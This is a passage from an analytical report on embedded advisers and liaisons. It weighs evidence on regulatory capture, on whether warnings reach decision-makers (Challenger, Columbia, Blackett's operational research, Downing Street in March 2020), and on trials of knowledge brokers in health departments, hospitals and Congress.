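The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed resident inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s. They have more protection from capture than most liaisons. The NRC pays them, limits how long they can stay at one plant and restricts their social ties with its staff. NRC rules also entitle them to enter the plant without notice, so their access doesn't depend on the operator's goodwill.

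These protections did not prevent a serious failure at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In March 2002, workers discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin stainless steel lining to hold back the high-pressure cooling water. In a 2004 review, GAO concluded that the NRC should have identified the corrosion. Inspectors knew about some warning signs, such as boric acid deposits, but did not recognise their importance. The NRC also regarded the plant as well run.

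This looks more like shared framing than reluctance to give bad news. An inspector who sees the same deposits every month, among engineers who regard them as a routine nuisance, may stop thinking of them as evidence of a leak. Kaplan and Mikes describe companies that similarly learn to tolerate minor defects and treat early signs of danger as false alarms. Rules about friendship and pay do little to prevent this, but a visitor new to the plant might ask what the deposits are. However, a case known because it went wrong cannot show whether resident inspectors miss more than visitors do.

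### Whether supervision changes behaviour

Better evidence comes from studies that compare organisations under more and less supervision. John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche (2021) studied what happened after an American regulator of savings banks moved a district office from Little Rock to Dallas in 1983. Many of the supervisory staff left instead of moving, and the number of examinations fell. Savings banks in the district then took more risks than comparable ones elsewhere, and more of them failed. The banks' behaviour did not prompt the move, so the fall in supervision probably caused much of the difference.

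The largest banks in each Federal Reserve district receive extra attention from supervisors. Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser (2020) compared these banks with others of similar size that were not among the largest in their own districts. The banks under closer supervision held safer loans, without growing more slowly or earning less. So contact with examiners does not usually make supervision worthless. But neither study compares resident examiners with visiting ones, and examiners have legal powers that a liaison lacks.

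Factory audits give more direct evidence about familiarity. Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill (2016) analysed almost 17,000 audits of working conditions at factories that supply global brands. Auditors reported fewer violations when they had inspected the same factory before, and when the factory paid for the audit. Any improvement in the factory between visits would not easily explain why it matters whether the same auditor returns.

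### What the remedies cost

These results support rotating liaisons and paying them from outside, although both measures have drawbacks. If a new liaison needs six months to learn the host's work and get to know its staff, that takes up a quarter of a two-year posting but only about 7% of a seven-year one. Overlapping postings would preserve some of this knowledge, but the incoming liaison would also pick up the outgoing one's assumptions. Rotation probably works better where the host's work is easy to learn than at nuclear plants, where a newcomer may take a long time to learn to tell a dangerous deposit from a harmless one.

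Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat on an experiment that included outside payment of pollution auditors. The regulator required industrial plants to hire private auditors. Plants normally chose and paid these auditors, who often reported illegal emissions as legal. For one group of plants, the regulator instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and the plants cut their pollution. Because the regulator made these changes together, the experiment cannot show how much outside payment would achieve without the repeated measurements.

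Liaisons employed by an outside body may be less independent than they seem. The weather service's forecasters in air traffic centres, for example, depend on FAA funding. A sending body that needs the host's money, or wants to show that its liaison programme is popular, may press its staff to please the host. If outside employment does make liaisons independent, some hosts will listen to them less, as EU governments did when they suspected that a warning served another country's interests.

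According to the Acronym Institute, the British government's review of the Iraq intelligence, led by Lord Butler, blamed nobody for deliberate distortion but found that the dossier had left out important caveats. It recommended that future chairmen of Scarlett's committee be demonstrably beyond influence, and therefore probably in their last job. This could reduce career dependence, because an adviser close to retirement has less to gain by pleasing anyone. But it would be an expensive way to fill dozens of posts, and it does nothing about friendship or shared assumptions.

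A second reporting line gives the liaison someone besides the host to warn. At JP Morgan Private Bank, risk managers reported both to the business they worked in and to an independent risk department. Yet in 2012, the same company's Chief Investment Office lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives, and the company's own investigation found that risk staff there had not been independent enough of the traders. A formal reporting line does little if the liaison's daily loyalties and future prospects lie with the host. If the second line does work, officials who know about it may stop thinking aloud in front of the liaison, who was embedded largely to learn of their plans early.

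Some organisations keep outside critics as well as, or instead of, embedded staff. Kaplan and Mikes describe a board of independent experts at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory that challenges each project's engineers at meetings once or twice a year. One member said "we tear each other apart". The board also decides how much money and time each project must hold in reserve: 10% to 20% for a simple extension of an earlier mission, and up to 75% for an entirely new component. Occasional meetings are enough because a spacecraft's risks change slowly, unlike those of a flood or a bank's trading. *Stepping into the unknown* describes a company that used both independent and embedded risk managers. This would suit hosts that face both slow-changing and fast-changing risks, if they can afford both kinds of manager.

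Publishing every warning would make it much harder to hide one. It would also discourage the host from sharing anything sensitive, and might make the liaison warn too often, since the public would see each missed flood but not the losses from each unnecessary closure. A confidential log that an outside body reads later would avoid some of these problems.

A log would work better if the liaison had to enter a probability every day, even with nothing to report. Forecasters in air traffic centres already brief on a fixed schedule. To withhold a warning, the liaison would have to write down a figure they knew was too low, which is harder than saying nothing and easier for someone else to check. The sending body could do this by giving the same data to a second forecaster who has never met the host, on perhaps one night in ten. Over 100 such nights in the earlier example, the second forecaster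 would warn about 17 times and a captured liaison only eight or nine.

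## Whether an adviser's warning reaches someone who can act on it

The fifth premise is that the warning reaches someone with the power to act, either directly or through the liaison's standing. The cases below involve advisers with very different rights: a contractor's representative at a shuttle launch, the technical authorities NASA later created, scientists on the staffs of British wartime commanders, and a data specialist in the prime minister's office.

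### The night before the Challenger launch

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between segments of the space shuttle's boosters against hot gas. On 28 January 1986 a joint in one booster failed, and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Allan McDonald was a senior representative at the Florida launch site for Morton Thiokol of Utah, which made the boosters. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident calls him Thiokol's liaison there, although he managed staff in Utah and did not work alongside NASA staff year-round.

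Late on the afternoon before the launch, an engineer in Utah telephoned McDonald about a forecast of extreme cold. McDonald got better figures, which put the temperature at the planned launch time at about 26°F (−3°C). He asked for the vice-president of engineering to be involved so that the engineers, not the programme's managers, would decide what temperature was safe. He also asked NASA's staff at the site for a conference call.

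Decisions about the shuttle passed through four levels. Contractors, at the lowest level, certified their own parts. Project managers at NASA's Marshall centre in Alabama formed the second level, including Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, and his superior, Stanley Reinartz. The programme manager, Arnold Aldrich, was at the third level, and Jesse Moore at headquarters was at the top.

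On the main call that evening, Thiokol advised against launching with O-rings colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. Mulloy disputed the reasoning. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the advice but would not recommend launching against it. This gave Thiokol something close to a veto. Its managers asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued against launching until they realised nobody was listening. A senior manager then told the vice-president of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol withdrew its objection, and another vice-president, Joseph Kilminster, signed a recommendation to launch.

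During the break, McDonald kept arguing with Mulloy and Reinartz in Florida. He said that if something went wrong, he would not want to tell a board of inquiry that he had approved a launch in conditions the booster was not qualified for. By his own account, he also refused to sign the launch recommendation. Mulloy testified that he knew of no request for McDonald's signature, and that Kilminster signed all such documents anyway. On either account, McDonald's refusal could not stop the launch, because Kilminster's signature was enough.

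The warning from the engineers who had opposed the launch never reached Aldrich. After a shorter call earlier that evening, Reinartz's deputy had advised telling Aldrich, but Reinartz testified that he had decided not to. Mulloy did speak to Aldrich at about 11.30 p.m., but about rough seas that might prevent ships from recovering the boosters' parachutes. NASA's launch criteria covered the weather in the recovery area but not the temperature of the joints.

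Marshall's director, William Lucas, heard of the concern twice. At 5 a.m. his managers told him that they and Thiokol had resolved it. He testified that he would have objected if he had known how many of Thiokol's engineers opposed the launch. He had obvious reasons to say so afterwards, and he was outside the formal chain for launch decisions. But a senior official who is told that a concern has been resolved has little reason to act on it.

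McDonald's words may have confused people who were not in the room with him. Just before the break, he asked his colleagues in Utah to consider Hardy's point that the second O-ring would be in position to seal if the first leaked. Hardy took this as support for launching. At the end of the call, Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Hardy, in Alabama, had heard only one apparently favourable remark from McDonald, while the managers in Florida had heard McDonald argue for delay.

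The engineers' case had weaknesses. Boisjoly could not say how likely a failure was, and an earlier flight at 75°F (24°C) had also leaked soot past a seal. Lund told the commission that Thiokol normally had to prove it was ready to fly, but that night it had tried to prove the booster would fail. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out that nobody could have proved all the seals would fail, because five held.

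The cost-loss model shows why this was the wrong test. If a short delay costs 1 and the loss of the shuttle and its crew costs 1,000, waiting is worthwhile when the chance of disaster exceeds 0.1%. Mulloy worried that a 53°F limit might keep the shuttle on the ground until April. Even if that longer delay cost 50, the threshold would be only 5%, but the engineers had to argue as though it were close to 100%.

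### How the group grew used to the damage

The commission blamed failures of communication and a management structure that let safety problems bypass senior officials. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues that the trouble began years earlier. She finds that the engineers and managers responsible for the boosters mostly followed NASA's rules, and argues that following them led to the disaster.

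She explains this as the normalisation of deviance. The design assumed that hot gas would never reach the O-rings. When engineers found the first damage, in 1981, they analysed it, concluded that the seal had a margin of safety and accepted the risk. They then compared later damage with what they had already accepted, not with the original design. Each step looked reasonable, but after several years the group kept flying despite damage that would have alarmed it at the start.

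Much of the testimony fits this account. In 1985, after a second O-ring showed erosion, Marshall placed a formal constraint on launches, and Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row. Neither Aldrich nor Moore knew about the constraint or the waivers. Even Boisjoly told the commission that some test results had made him comfortable with continuing to fly in normal conditions. On 27 January, he opposed going far outside the range of earlier flights.

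NASA's *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall centre, reports the commission's conclusion that managers knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. The commission also thought the officials in charge were highly unlikely to have launched if they had known all the facts. Vaughan's account makes this less certain. If Mulloy had told Aldrich about the O-rings, he would probably have described them the way he understood them, as a familiar risk that the experts had just reviewed.

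A liaison who attends a group's reviews and reads its reports will learn what the group regards as normal, and may then warn only about departures from it. Such a liaison would have noticed the cold on 27 January, but might have said nothing about the erosion on warmer flights. The resident inspectors at Davis-Besse seem to have made a similar mistake about boric acid. This can happen even when friendship and career interest don't influence the liaison. One defence is to compare each new result with the original design requirement as well as with the last result, and to give this job to someone who did not help to approve the earlier exceptions.

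However, time in the group does not fully explain who objected. McDonald had been on the booster programme for less than three years and doubted that it had ever qualified the whole motor for temperatures as low as 40°F. Boisjoly, who had been there longer, objected just as strongly.

### A separate line of authority at NASA

On 1 February 2003 a second shuttle, Columbia, broke up as it returned to Earth, killing its crew of seven. Insulating foam had struck the left wing during launch. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers asked for photographs of the wing, but managers did not pursue the requests. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that August that the engineers had once again had to prove that the situation was unsafe. Vaughan contributed to the board's work, and the report drew parallels with Challenger.

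The board recommended a technical authority that would control the shuttle's technical requirements and decide on all waivers to them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Under this system, Mulloy could not have waived his own launch constraint. NASA tried a version of this, then settled on three lines of authority, for engineering, safety and crew health, that run alongside the line of programme managers. A specialist who disagrees with a programme manager can file a formal dissent, and the dispute can go up both lines as far as NASA's administrator.

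An early test came in June 2006, at the review before the shuttle Discovery's second flight after the Columbia accident. NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, recorded that the shuttle was not ready, because foam could still break away from parts of the fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, heard their reasons and decided to launch. Scolese and O'Connor did not try to block the decision, because a crew with a damaged shuttle could have sheltered on the International Space Station. Discovery flew in July and returned safely.

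The safe return does not show that Griffin was right. But this warning got much further than McDonald's had. Griffin had the power to act on it, heard it directly from the people who gave it, understood it, and publicly took responsibility for overruling it. The fifth premise therefore held, although the warning did not change the decision.

The result was different in 2024, when Boeing's Starliner capsule carried two astronauts to the space station. Some of its thrusters failed on the way and it leaked helium. Boeing maintained that the capsule could bring the crew home, but NASA's senior officials, including those responsible for engineering and safety, met in August and agreed to bring it back empty. It landed without serious trouble. Bill Nelson, then NASA's administrator, said the memory of Challenger and Columbia had influenced the decision, so the formal system may not have been the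 only reason for it.

In its investigation of the Starliner flight, released in February 2026, NASA harshly criticized leadership and decision-making and described arguments over the crew's return that became unprofessional. Two decades after the reform, engineers had a formal way to dissent, but it had not made dissent comfortable. This may matter most for disputes that never become formal, because an engineer who expects a hostile meeting may decide not to raise a concern they're unsure about.

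### Scientists on the commander's staff

Operational research began in Britain shortly before the Second World War, when scientists started using records of real operations to advise military commanders. In September 1940 Frederick Pile, the head of Anti-Aircraft Command, took on the physicist Patrick Blackett as his scientific adviser. The command recruited a group of young scientists, known as "Blackett's Circus", to make anti-aircraft fire more accurate (Copp, 1994, *Operation Research and 21 Army Group*). In March 1941 Blackett moved to Coastal Command, whose aircraft hunted German submarines. There he could study tactics as well as equipment.

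Blackett explained his rules to senior naval staff that September. He said scientists should work in or near the operations room, because the signals, track charts and combat reports they needed were too secret to send to distant laboratories. The head of the section should report directly to the commander-in-chief, and the scientists should advise without giving orders. A record of the talk in the Royal Society's *Scientists at the Operational Level* quotes his hope that numerical thinking would help avoid "running the war by gusts of emotion". The talk led to his appointment as the Admiralty's chief adviser on operational research that December.

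These rules gave Blackett two things that McDonald lacked: he could see the evidence for himself, and no middle manager decided whether the commander would hear his conclusions.

Blackett's section worked, for example, on the colour of Coastal Command's aircraft. The aircraft were black, which made them easy to see against a cloudy daytime sky, and a submarine's crew that saw one early enough could dive. The section tested lighter paint, and the command adopted white. According to HistoryNet, more than two-thirds of surfaced submarines had been escaping detection by approaching patrols, and the scientists calculated that the new paint cut this to as few as 10% under the best conditions.

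The apparent rise in the share of submarines detected, from under a third to nine-tenths, or nearly threefold, comes from comparing the best conditions after the change with a more general figure from before it. Blackett later estimated that the aircraft would catch only about 30% more submarines on the surface, which is still a large gain for the cost of some paint.

The same problem arises with the section's most famous recommendation, which was to set depth charges to explode at a shallower depth. Aircrews had set them to explode at about 100 feet because they assumed a submarine would have time to dive. The physicist E. J. Williams worked out that most of the submarines worth attacking were still at or near the surface, so the charges exploded too deep to harm them. Coastal Command moved in stages to a setting of about 25 feet, and attacks became much deadlier. But the command introduced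 a more powerful explosive and better training over the same period, so historians can't say exactly how much of the improvement came from the new setting. The Naval Submarine League's *World War II Operations Research* claims that improvements "by factors of 3 or 10 were common", which calls for similar caution.

These recommendations were also unusually easy to accept because they cost little, a commander could reverse them within days, and the results appeared in the next few months' records. HistoryNet reports that regular officers came to respect the scientists' results, though they never entirely lost their suspicion of the scientists themselves.

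The same arrangement seems to have worked badly at Bomber Command. Its operational research section had about fifty people at its peak, and its head, Basil Dickins, also had access to the commander-in-chief, Sir Arthur Harris. The physicist Freeman Dyson, who worked there as a young man, told Web of Stories that Dickins never told Harris anything Harris did not want to hear, and that this made the section useless. Dyson was a junior and unsympathetic witness speaking many years later, and he may not have known what Dickins said in private. If Dyson was right, direct access achieved little because Dickins would not use it to give Harris unwelcome advice.

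Blackett later lost a much bigger argument, over the bombing of Germany. In 1942 Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's friend and scientific adviser, estimated how many Germans British bombing could make homeless. According to C. P. Snow's *Science and Government* (1961), Blackett thought the estimate was six times too high, and Henry Tizard, another leading government scientist, thought it was five times too high. A survey after the war found it was about ten times too high. Blackett held a senior Admiralty post, but this did not help him against Cherwell, whom Churchill trusted as a friend. Snow probably exaggerates the consequences of this defeat, because the government had already ordered the bombing of German cities before Cherwell wrote.

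### Downing Street in March 2020

Ben Warner was trusted but had very little standing. He was a physicist turned data scientist, not an epidemiologist, and joined the British prime minister's office in December 2019 at the suggestion of Dominic Cummings, Boris Johnson's chief adviser. Warner (2023) told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry in *First Witness Statement of Ben Warner* that the office had no specialist in science, data or technology when he arrived. The office employed him, so he was an in-house expert rather than a liaison from an outside body.

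On 12 February 2020, as they walked out of a pandemic exercise, he asked the chief scientific adviser, Patrick Vallance, if he could join the government's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE). He attended his first meeting the next day. Two weeks later, at Cummings's request, he also gained access to the government's crisis meetings. He went to nearly every SAGE meeting after his first but spoke at only about ten, by his own estimate, and did most of his work in private conversations with members.

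The government then planned to slow the epidemic without stopping it, a strategy called mitigation. The alternative, suppression, meant cutting infections to a low level and keeping them there, which would probably require a lockdown. In the worst-case planning figures, 80% of people would catch the virus and 1% of those would die, which is about 540,000 deaths in a population of 67 million. Warner saw that the 1% figure was valid only if hospitals kept working. If they ran out of beds, patients with Covid-19, heart attacks and strokes would die when they could have been saved.

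On 10 March Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist at Imperial College London and a member of SAGE, sent Warner a paper that predicted 4,000 to 6,000 deaths a day at the peak. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), Ferguson later said he would not have sent it if he had been satisfied that SAGE was conveying his views properly. At about the same time, another SAGE member, Angela McLean, asked Warner whether senior decision-makers really understood what mitigation would mean.

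Neither Ferguson nor McLean was yet asking for a lockdown. Ferguson wrote that if the prime minister and Cabinet understood the likely deaths and were still willing to proceed, their decision would have a rational basis. He and McLean most feared that ministers would choose mitigation without understanding it and then abandon it mid-crisis. Warner, who had become a second route for experts who did not trust the first, promised to pass this on.

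On 13 March Warner asked SAGE whether the planned measures were enough. As he remembers it, Ferguson and two other members said forcefully that they were not. According to the minutes, the group's modellers would look into it. That evening he told Cummings and several officials that the strategy had to change. On Saturday 14 March he and Cummings used a whiteboard to explain to Johnson that the existing plan would overwhelm the health service. Warner recalls broad agreement, including from Johnson, to move to suppression. The lockdown began nine days later, on 23 March.

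It is unclear how much of this was due to Warner. His statement is an interested party's account, which he wrote more than three years later and without some of his emails. The BBC's *The private notes and secret documents that tell the inside story* supports part of it by identifying him in a photograph beside Cummings and a whiteboard in Johnson's office that Saturday. It is harder to establish what would have happened if he had not been there.

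Other developments were pushing the government in the same direction. On 13 March SAGE realised that delays in its data had hidden many infections. The health service was also getting a clearer picture of how many beds it would lack. On 15 March Ferguson sent Vallance and the chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, what Warner believes were the first results for stricter measures. The same day, McLean sent SAGE a graph almost identical to the one on the whiteboard. Cummings also told Johnson that day, in a message reproduced by the Saudi Gazette, that Vallance was "on board" with the new plan. SAGE changed its formal advice on 16 March.

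Johnson would therefore probably have heard much the same argument through official channels by Monday 16 March, two days after Warner's briefing. Warner may deserve some credit for the official change too, because his question at SAGE helped start the discussion. A reasonable guess is that he brought the change of strategy forward by a few days at most, and he may not have changed the date of the lockdown at all.

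Locking down even one day earlier could have prevented thousands of deaths. In its November 2025 report, the inquiry estimated that a lockdown on 16 March would have reduced deaths in the first wave by 48%, or about 23,000, according to Garden Court North's *Covid-19 Inquiry’s Module 2 Report finds “inexcusable” mistakes*. Garden Court North's barristers represent bereaved families, but the figure is the inquiry's. It implies about 48,000 first-wave deaths in all. If each day's delay raised the total by the same proportion, a lockdown one day earlier would have reduced it by about 9%, or roughly 4,300 deaths. The inquiry's estimate depends on assumptions about how the virus would have spread and how people would have behaved, so this calculation does too.

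Heather Hallett, chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, found that the response of the UK's governments was often "too little, too late". According to the inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025), the lockdowns saved lives but became inevitable only because of what those governments had done and failed to do. Hugh Pym, the BBC's health editor, summarised the report as finding that containment had failed by 12 March and that the experts did not advise a change because they did not know how widely the virus was spreading. The report also criticised Whitty for not wanting the UK to be the first country to abandon containment.

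Much of the failure, then, came before there was a clear warning to pass on. Warner had attended SAGE since mid-February. His notes from 27 February mention a lockdown policy, but he does not think he was arguing for one yet. An adviser who relies on a group of experts for his facts will usually share their factual mistakes.

### Which rights mattered

| Adviser | What the adviser knew | Whom they could reach | What right they had | What happened |
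|---|---|---|---|---|
| McDonald, 1986 | Engineers opposed launching in the cold | Marshall's project managers | To advise, and to withhold a signature that others could supply | NASA launched |
| Scolese and O'Connor, 2006 | Foam could still break off the tank | NASA's administrator | To record formal dissent and appeal | The administrator overruled them |
| Blackett, 1941 | Submarine crews could easily see black aircraft | The commander-in-chief | To see operational data and report directly | The command changed the paint |
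| Dickins, 1940s | How Bomber Command's raids were going | The commander-in-chief | Similar to Blackett's | By Dyson's account, he gave no unwelcome advice |
| Warner, 2020 | Hospitals would run out of beds | The prime minister, through Cummings | To attend meetings, while his patrons allowed it | The strategy changed |

McDonald's case shows that the right to refuse a signature gives an adviser little power if somebody else can sign. An effective version would require the approval of one named person, with no substitutes, which would give that person a veto. But the more people have vetoes, the more safe launches they will block. If ten specialists each wrongly objected to 5% of safe launches, and their mistakes were independent, together they would block about 40% of safe launches (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Managers would soon look for ways around the vetoes.

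A right of appeal causes less delay, because the senior official can overrule a bad objection in an hour. It would also have suited the Challenger case, where Aldrich could be reached by telephone and Mulloy was already speaking to him. But an appeal depends on a tired, outnumbered person deciding late at night to go over a customer's head. A duty on the person who receives the warning may work better. NASA could have required Reinartz to report any safety objection that a contractor had made and then withdrawn, in the engineers' own words.

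Mulloy's defence is partly persuasive. He said that project managers handle many problems that never reach the programme manager, and an official who hears about all of them will soon stop listening. A rule could limit the duty to report to the most dangerous components. NASA had classified the O-rings in 1982 as parts with no backup whose failure could destroy the shuttle, so even a narrow rule would have covered them.

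Access to evidence is easier to overlook. Blackett could check a commander's beliefs against the combat reports. Warner sat in meetings with both the experts and the officials, so he noticed that nobody had given Johnson a clear choice between the two strategies. A liaison who heard only the officials or only the experts could not have seen that gap. A right to publish instead puts pressure on the host from outside. Some evaluators inside AI companies have negotiated this right.

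An adviser with a formal post can get a warning heard even without the decision-maker's trust. Griffin had to hear Scolese and O'Connor whether or not he liked them, and their posts would have continued under a new administrator. Warner's access, by contrast, began with Cummings, who left Downing Street in late 2020.

But neither an adviser's standing nor trust alone can make a decision-maker believe a warning or accept the drawbacks of acting on it. In September 2020 SAGE recommended a short lockdown to slow a second wave. Warner and Cummings were both still in Downing Street, and the advice reached Johnson directly, but he did not impose a second national lockdown until 5 November.

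NASA's records of formal dissents would allow a better test than these famous cases. Researchers could count how many dissents reached each level, how often the decision changed, and how often the feared problem appeared afterwards, including on flights that nobody remembers. A small number of dissents could mean either that engineers settle disputes early or that they are afraid to file dissents, so researchers would also have to interview engineers who had considered filing one and decided against it.

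## What trials and evaluations of placed advisers have found

The five premises concern the steps between a warning and an action. A trial could test the conclusion directly by placing liaisons with randomly chosen hosts and comparing the hosts' decisions with those of decision-makers who had no liaison. No published trial appears to have done this for warnings. The closest ones involve knowledge brokers, or meetings between researchers and legislators, and in most of them the adviser worked outside the decision-makers' organizations.

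Trials like these are unusual. *What Works to Promote Research-Policy Engagement?* (Kathryn Oliver and colleagues, 2022) found more than 1,900 schemes that bring researchers and policymakers together, run by 513 organisations, but public evaluations of only about 6% of them. *The effectiveness of knowledge translation strategies used in public health* (LaRocca, Yost and colleagues, 2012) screened more than 64,000 titles from 2000 to 2010 and found five studies that met its criteria. Programmes with several components changed what staff knew but not what they did. In one of the five studies, Norwegian practitioners who had a workshop, an information service, a discussion list and newsletters learned more about evidence-based public health than a group with only library access. A liaison programme that tested only the host's knowledge could likewise appear successful without changing the host's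 decisions.

### Brokers for Canadian health departments

In the best-known trial of a knowledge broker, *A randomized controlled trial evaluating the impact of knowledge translation and exchange*, Dobbins, Hanna and colleagues (2009) invited all 141 of Canada's public health departments to take part, and 108 agreed. The trial focused on how to help children keep a healthy weight. For a year, 36 departments had access to an online registry of research reviews. Another 36 had the registry and seven weekly emails, each sending a manager a relevant review with a short summary. The last 36 had the registry, the emails and a broker.

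The main outcome was the manager's own rating, from 1 to 7, of how much research had counted in a recent decision. Ratings rose in all three groups, with no significant difference between them. Dobbins and colleagues suspected that the question was too vague. For a second measure, they listed 11 policies and programmes that the reviews supported and asked how many each department was running.

| What the departments received | Programmes at the start | Programmes at the end | Change |
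|---|---|---|---|
| Registry | 6.5 | 6.2 | −0.3 |
| Registry and emails | 5.5 | 6.9 | +1.4 |
| Registry, emails and broker | 6.5 | 6.1 | −0.5 |

On this measure, the departments that received emails gained 1.67 programmes relative to those with only the registry (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 2.97). The departments with a broker showed no significant change. But the email group began about one programme behind the others and finished only about 0.7 ahead of the registry group, so some of its gain may be regression to the mean, in which unusually low first scores tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.

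It is also odd that the broker group did worse than the email group, since managers in the broker group received the same emails. Dobbins and colleagues suggest that the broker's lessons in finding and judging research may have slowed decisions, or that so much support may have obscured the main message. Chance or poor measurement could also explain the result. A different person answered the second survey in 30% of departments, and many managers did not know about every programme their department ran. Turnover matters for liaisons too, because trust built with one official may disappear when that official leaves.

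The results varied with how much a department valued research. In departments that managers rated 4 out of 7, the broker group improved most. In departments rated 6, the email group improved most and the broker group's count fell. This makes sense if departments that already value research need only the right paper, while others need someone to help them use it. Dobbins and colleagues had expected departments that valued research less to benefit less. They describe the broker's benefit in these departments as a trend in one passage and as significant in another, and they also examined several other departmental characteristics. If the pattern holds, liaisons would help most in the departments least likely to ask for one. It is worth testing again, but it is too uncertain to use in deciding where to place liaisons.

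The broker was hardly embedded in the departments. Dobbins, Robeson and colleagues (2009) report in *A description of a knowledge broker role* that one full-time broker served 30 English-speaking departments, and a second, working the equivalent of one day a week, served the six French-speaking ones. The full-time broker worked mostly by email and telephone, contacted each manager at least once a month, ran regional workshops and offered each department a single visit of one or two days. In a working year of 225 days, this broker had seven and a half days for each department, including preparation. About 15% of departments never engaged with their broker, and a similar share engaged only a little.

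The trial therefore provides little evidence about a specialist who works beside the decision-maker every day, but it weakens the more modest claim that some personal contact is always better than a well-targeted message.

### Weekend staffing in hospitals

A later trial in Australia and New Zealand used hospital records instead of managers' ratings. *Implementation of evidence-based weekend service recommendations for allied health managers* (Sarkies, White and colleagues, 2018) sets out the plan. Managers had to decide how much physiotherapy, occupational therapy and similar care to provide at weekends. Research showed that this care shortened stays on rehabilitation wards, but its benefits on general medical and surgical wards were less clear. Hospitals often provided more of it on the general wards.

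One group of managers carried on as usual. A second received a document recommending that they cut nearly all weekend care on general wards and add some on rehabilitation wards. A third received the document and access to a broker, who was to give each manager a one-hour consultation, a one-hour group webinar and monthly follow-ups for a year.

Sarkies, Robins and colleagues (2021) reported results for 45 hospitals and hospital networks in *Effectiveness of knowledge brokering and recommendation dissemination for influencing healthcare resource allocation*. No hospital or network with a knowledge broker or in the comparison group moved closer to the recommendations. Three of the 16 that received only the recommendations document moved part of the way towards them.

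The groups were too small and too different to show that written advice worked better, although the result again appears to favour it. Sarkies and colleagues wanted 25 organisations in each group but had only 14 to 16, because many hospitals shared decision-makers. Eight of the 14 organisations in the broker group already followed part of the advice at the start, compared with one in the document group and none in the comparison group. Five of the 14 in the broker group offered no weekend care, which automatically satisfied the advice on general wards. The 95% confidence interval for the broker's effect on organisations ran from about −7,000 to +7,000, where zero means no effect, so the trial could not rule out a large effect in either direction.

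The results for individual wards are more informative. Among wards with complete data, the odds of following the recommendations were 0.78 times as high with a broker as without one, with an interval of 0.48 to 1.28, so a large benefit from this kind of broker looks unlikely. In one analysis, patients in the broker group went home about 0.7 days sooner than the comparison group. However, most wards supplied no usable figures on length of stay, and there was no change in weekend care to explain the difference.

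Managers made little use of the broker. Only two organisations took part in more than two webinars, and those who declined most often said that they wanted to make the decision internally. *Translating evidence into practice*, a companion study, notes that nobody was obliged to consult the broker or change anything. Sarkies and colleagues suggest that a broker inside the organisation might have more influence. That is plausible, because a colleague can take part in an internal decision. But managers who want to keep control could still leave an internal broker out of meetings.

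Managers were enthusiastic about the advice to provide more weekend care on rehabilitation wards, but wary of the advice to cut it on general wards. Earlier research had found that staff saw such cuts as a threat to their professional identity. The evidence for the cuts was also weaker, so the managers' resistance may have been partly reasonable. Sarkies and colleagues compare their results with a trial by Minian and colleagues, in which a remote broker tried to get clinics to offer help with low mood to patients who were giving up smoking. The broker did no better than generic emails, although the subject was less threatening.

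### Researchers and members of Congress

In the most encouraging trial, *Lawmakers' use of scientific evidence can be improved*, Crowley, Scott and colleagues (2021) randomly divided 96 US congressional offices into two groups. The organisers asked staff in one group what they needed to know about child and family policy and introduced them to small teams of researchers, who could then write briefs, speak at hearings or comment on draft bills. The other group received research-based materials that were already public. *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* reports that ten offices in an earlier pilot made 79 requests, so there was clearly some demand for the service.

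Over the next six months, the offices in the trial introduced 405 bills on children and families, of which 108 contained language about research. Compared with the comparison group, about 23% more of the offices with researchers introduced at least one bill containing such language. Their staff also placed 7% more value on research as a way of understanding issues (Weiss's "conceptual use"), but no more value on using it directly to develop policy ("instrumental use").

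The count of bills is the stronger result, because it comes from the public record. But Crowley and colleagues counted bills that called for a study as well as bills that drew on one, and a sponsor can cite research to support a bill they had already decided to write. They did not assess whether the bills improved or whether Congress passed them. Crowley and Scott add in *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together* (Issues in Science and Technology) that federal behavioural health bills that cited scientific evidence were more than three times as likely to become law. This could be because the members who prepare bills most carefully are also the best at getting them passed.

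Most of the same group's later work is less directly about decisions. *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement* describes a trial in which state legislators received up to 75 emails summarising research during the first year of the pandemic. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, 3,034 legislators were in the email group and 1,016 in the comparison group. The trial measured how often they used research language on social media, which can show a change in how legislators talk but not in how they vote. In *Bridging Public Health Research and State-Level Policy*, Hoelscher, van den Berg and colleagues (2024) describe how they adapted the congressional programme for Texas and what the researchers knew about policy at the start. Penn State University's *Testing Strategies to Improve Substance Misuse Prevention Research Use*, a registered trial in 30 states, is designed to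 test the programme on a larger scale.

An older experiment by members of this group suggests that longer relationships can improve leaders' knowledge of prevention programmes. The researchers followed more than 400 local leaders from schools, the police and parents' organisations for over five years. Leaders in the programme were twice as likely as those in the comparison group to identify a prevention programme with evidence behind it, and nearly three times as likely to understand how to run one. Later work found that young people in these communities misused drugs and alcohol less. But the leaders also had help putting programmes into practice, so the lower misuse doesn't show that advice alone works.

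### Science fellows and embedded researchers

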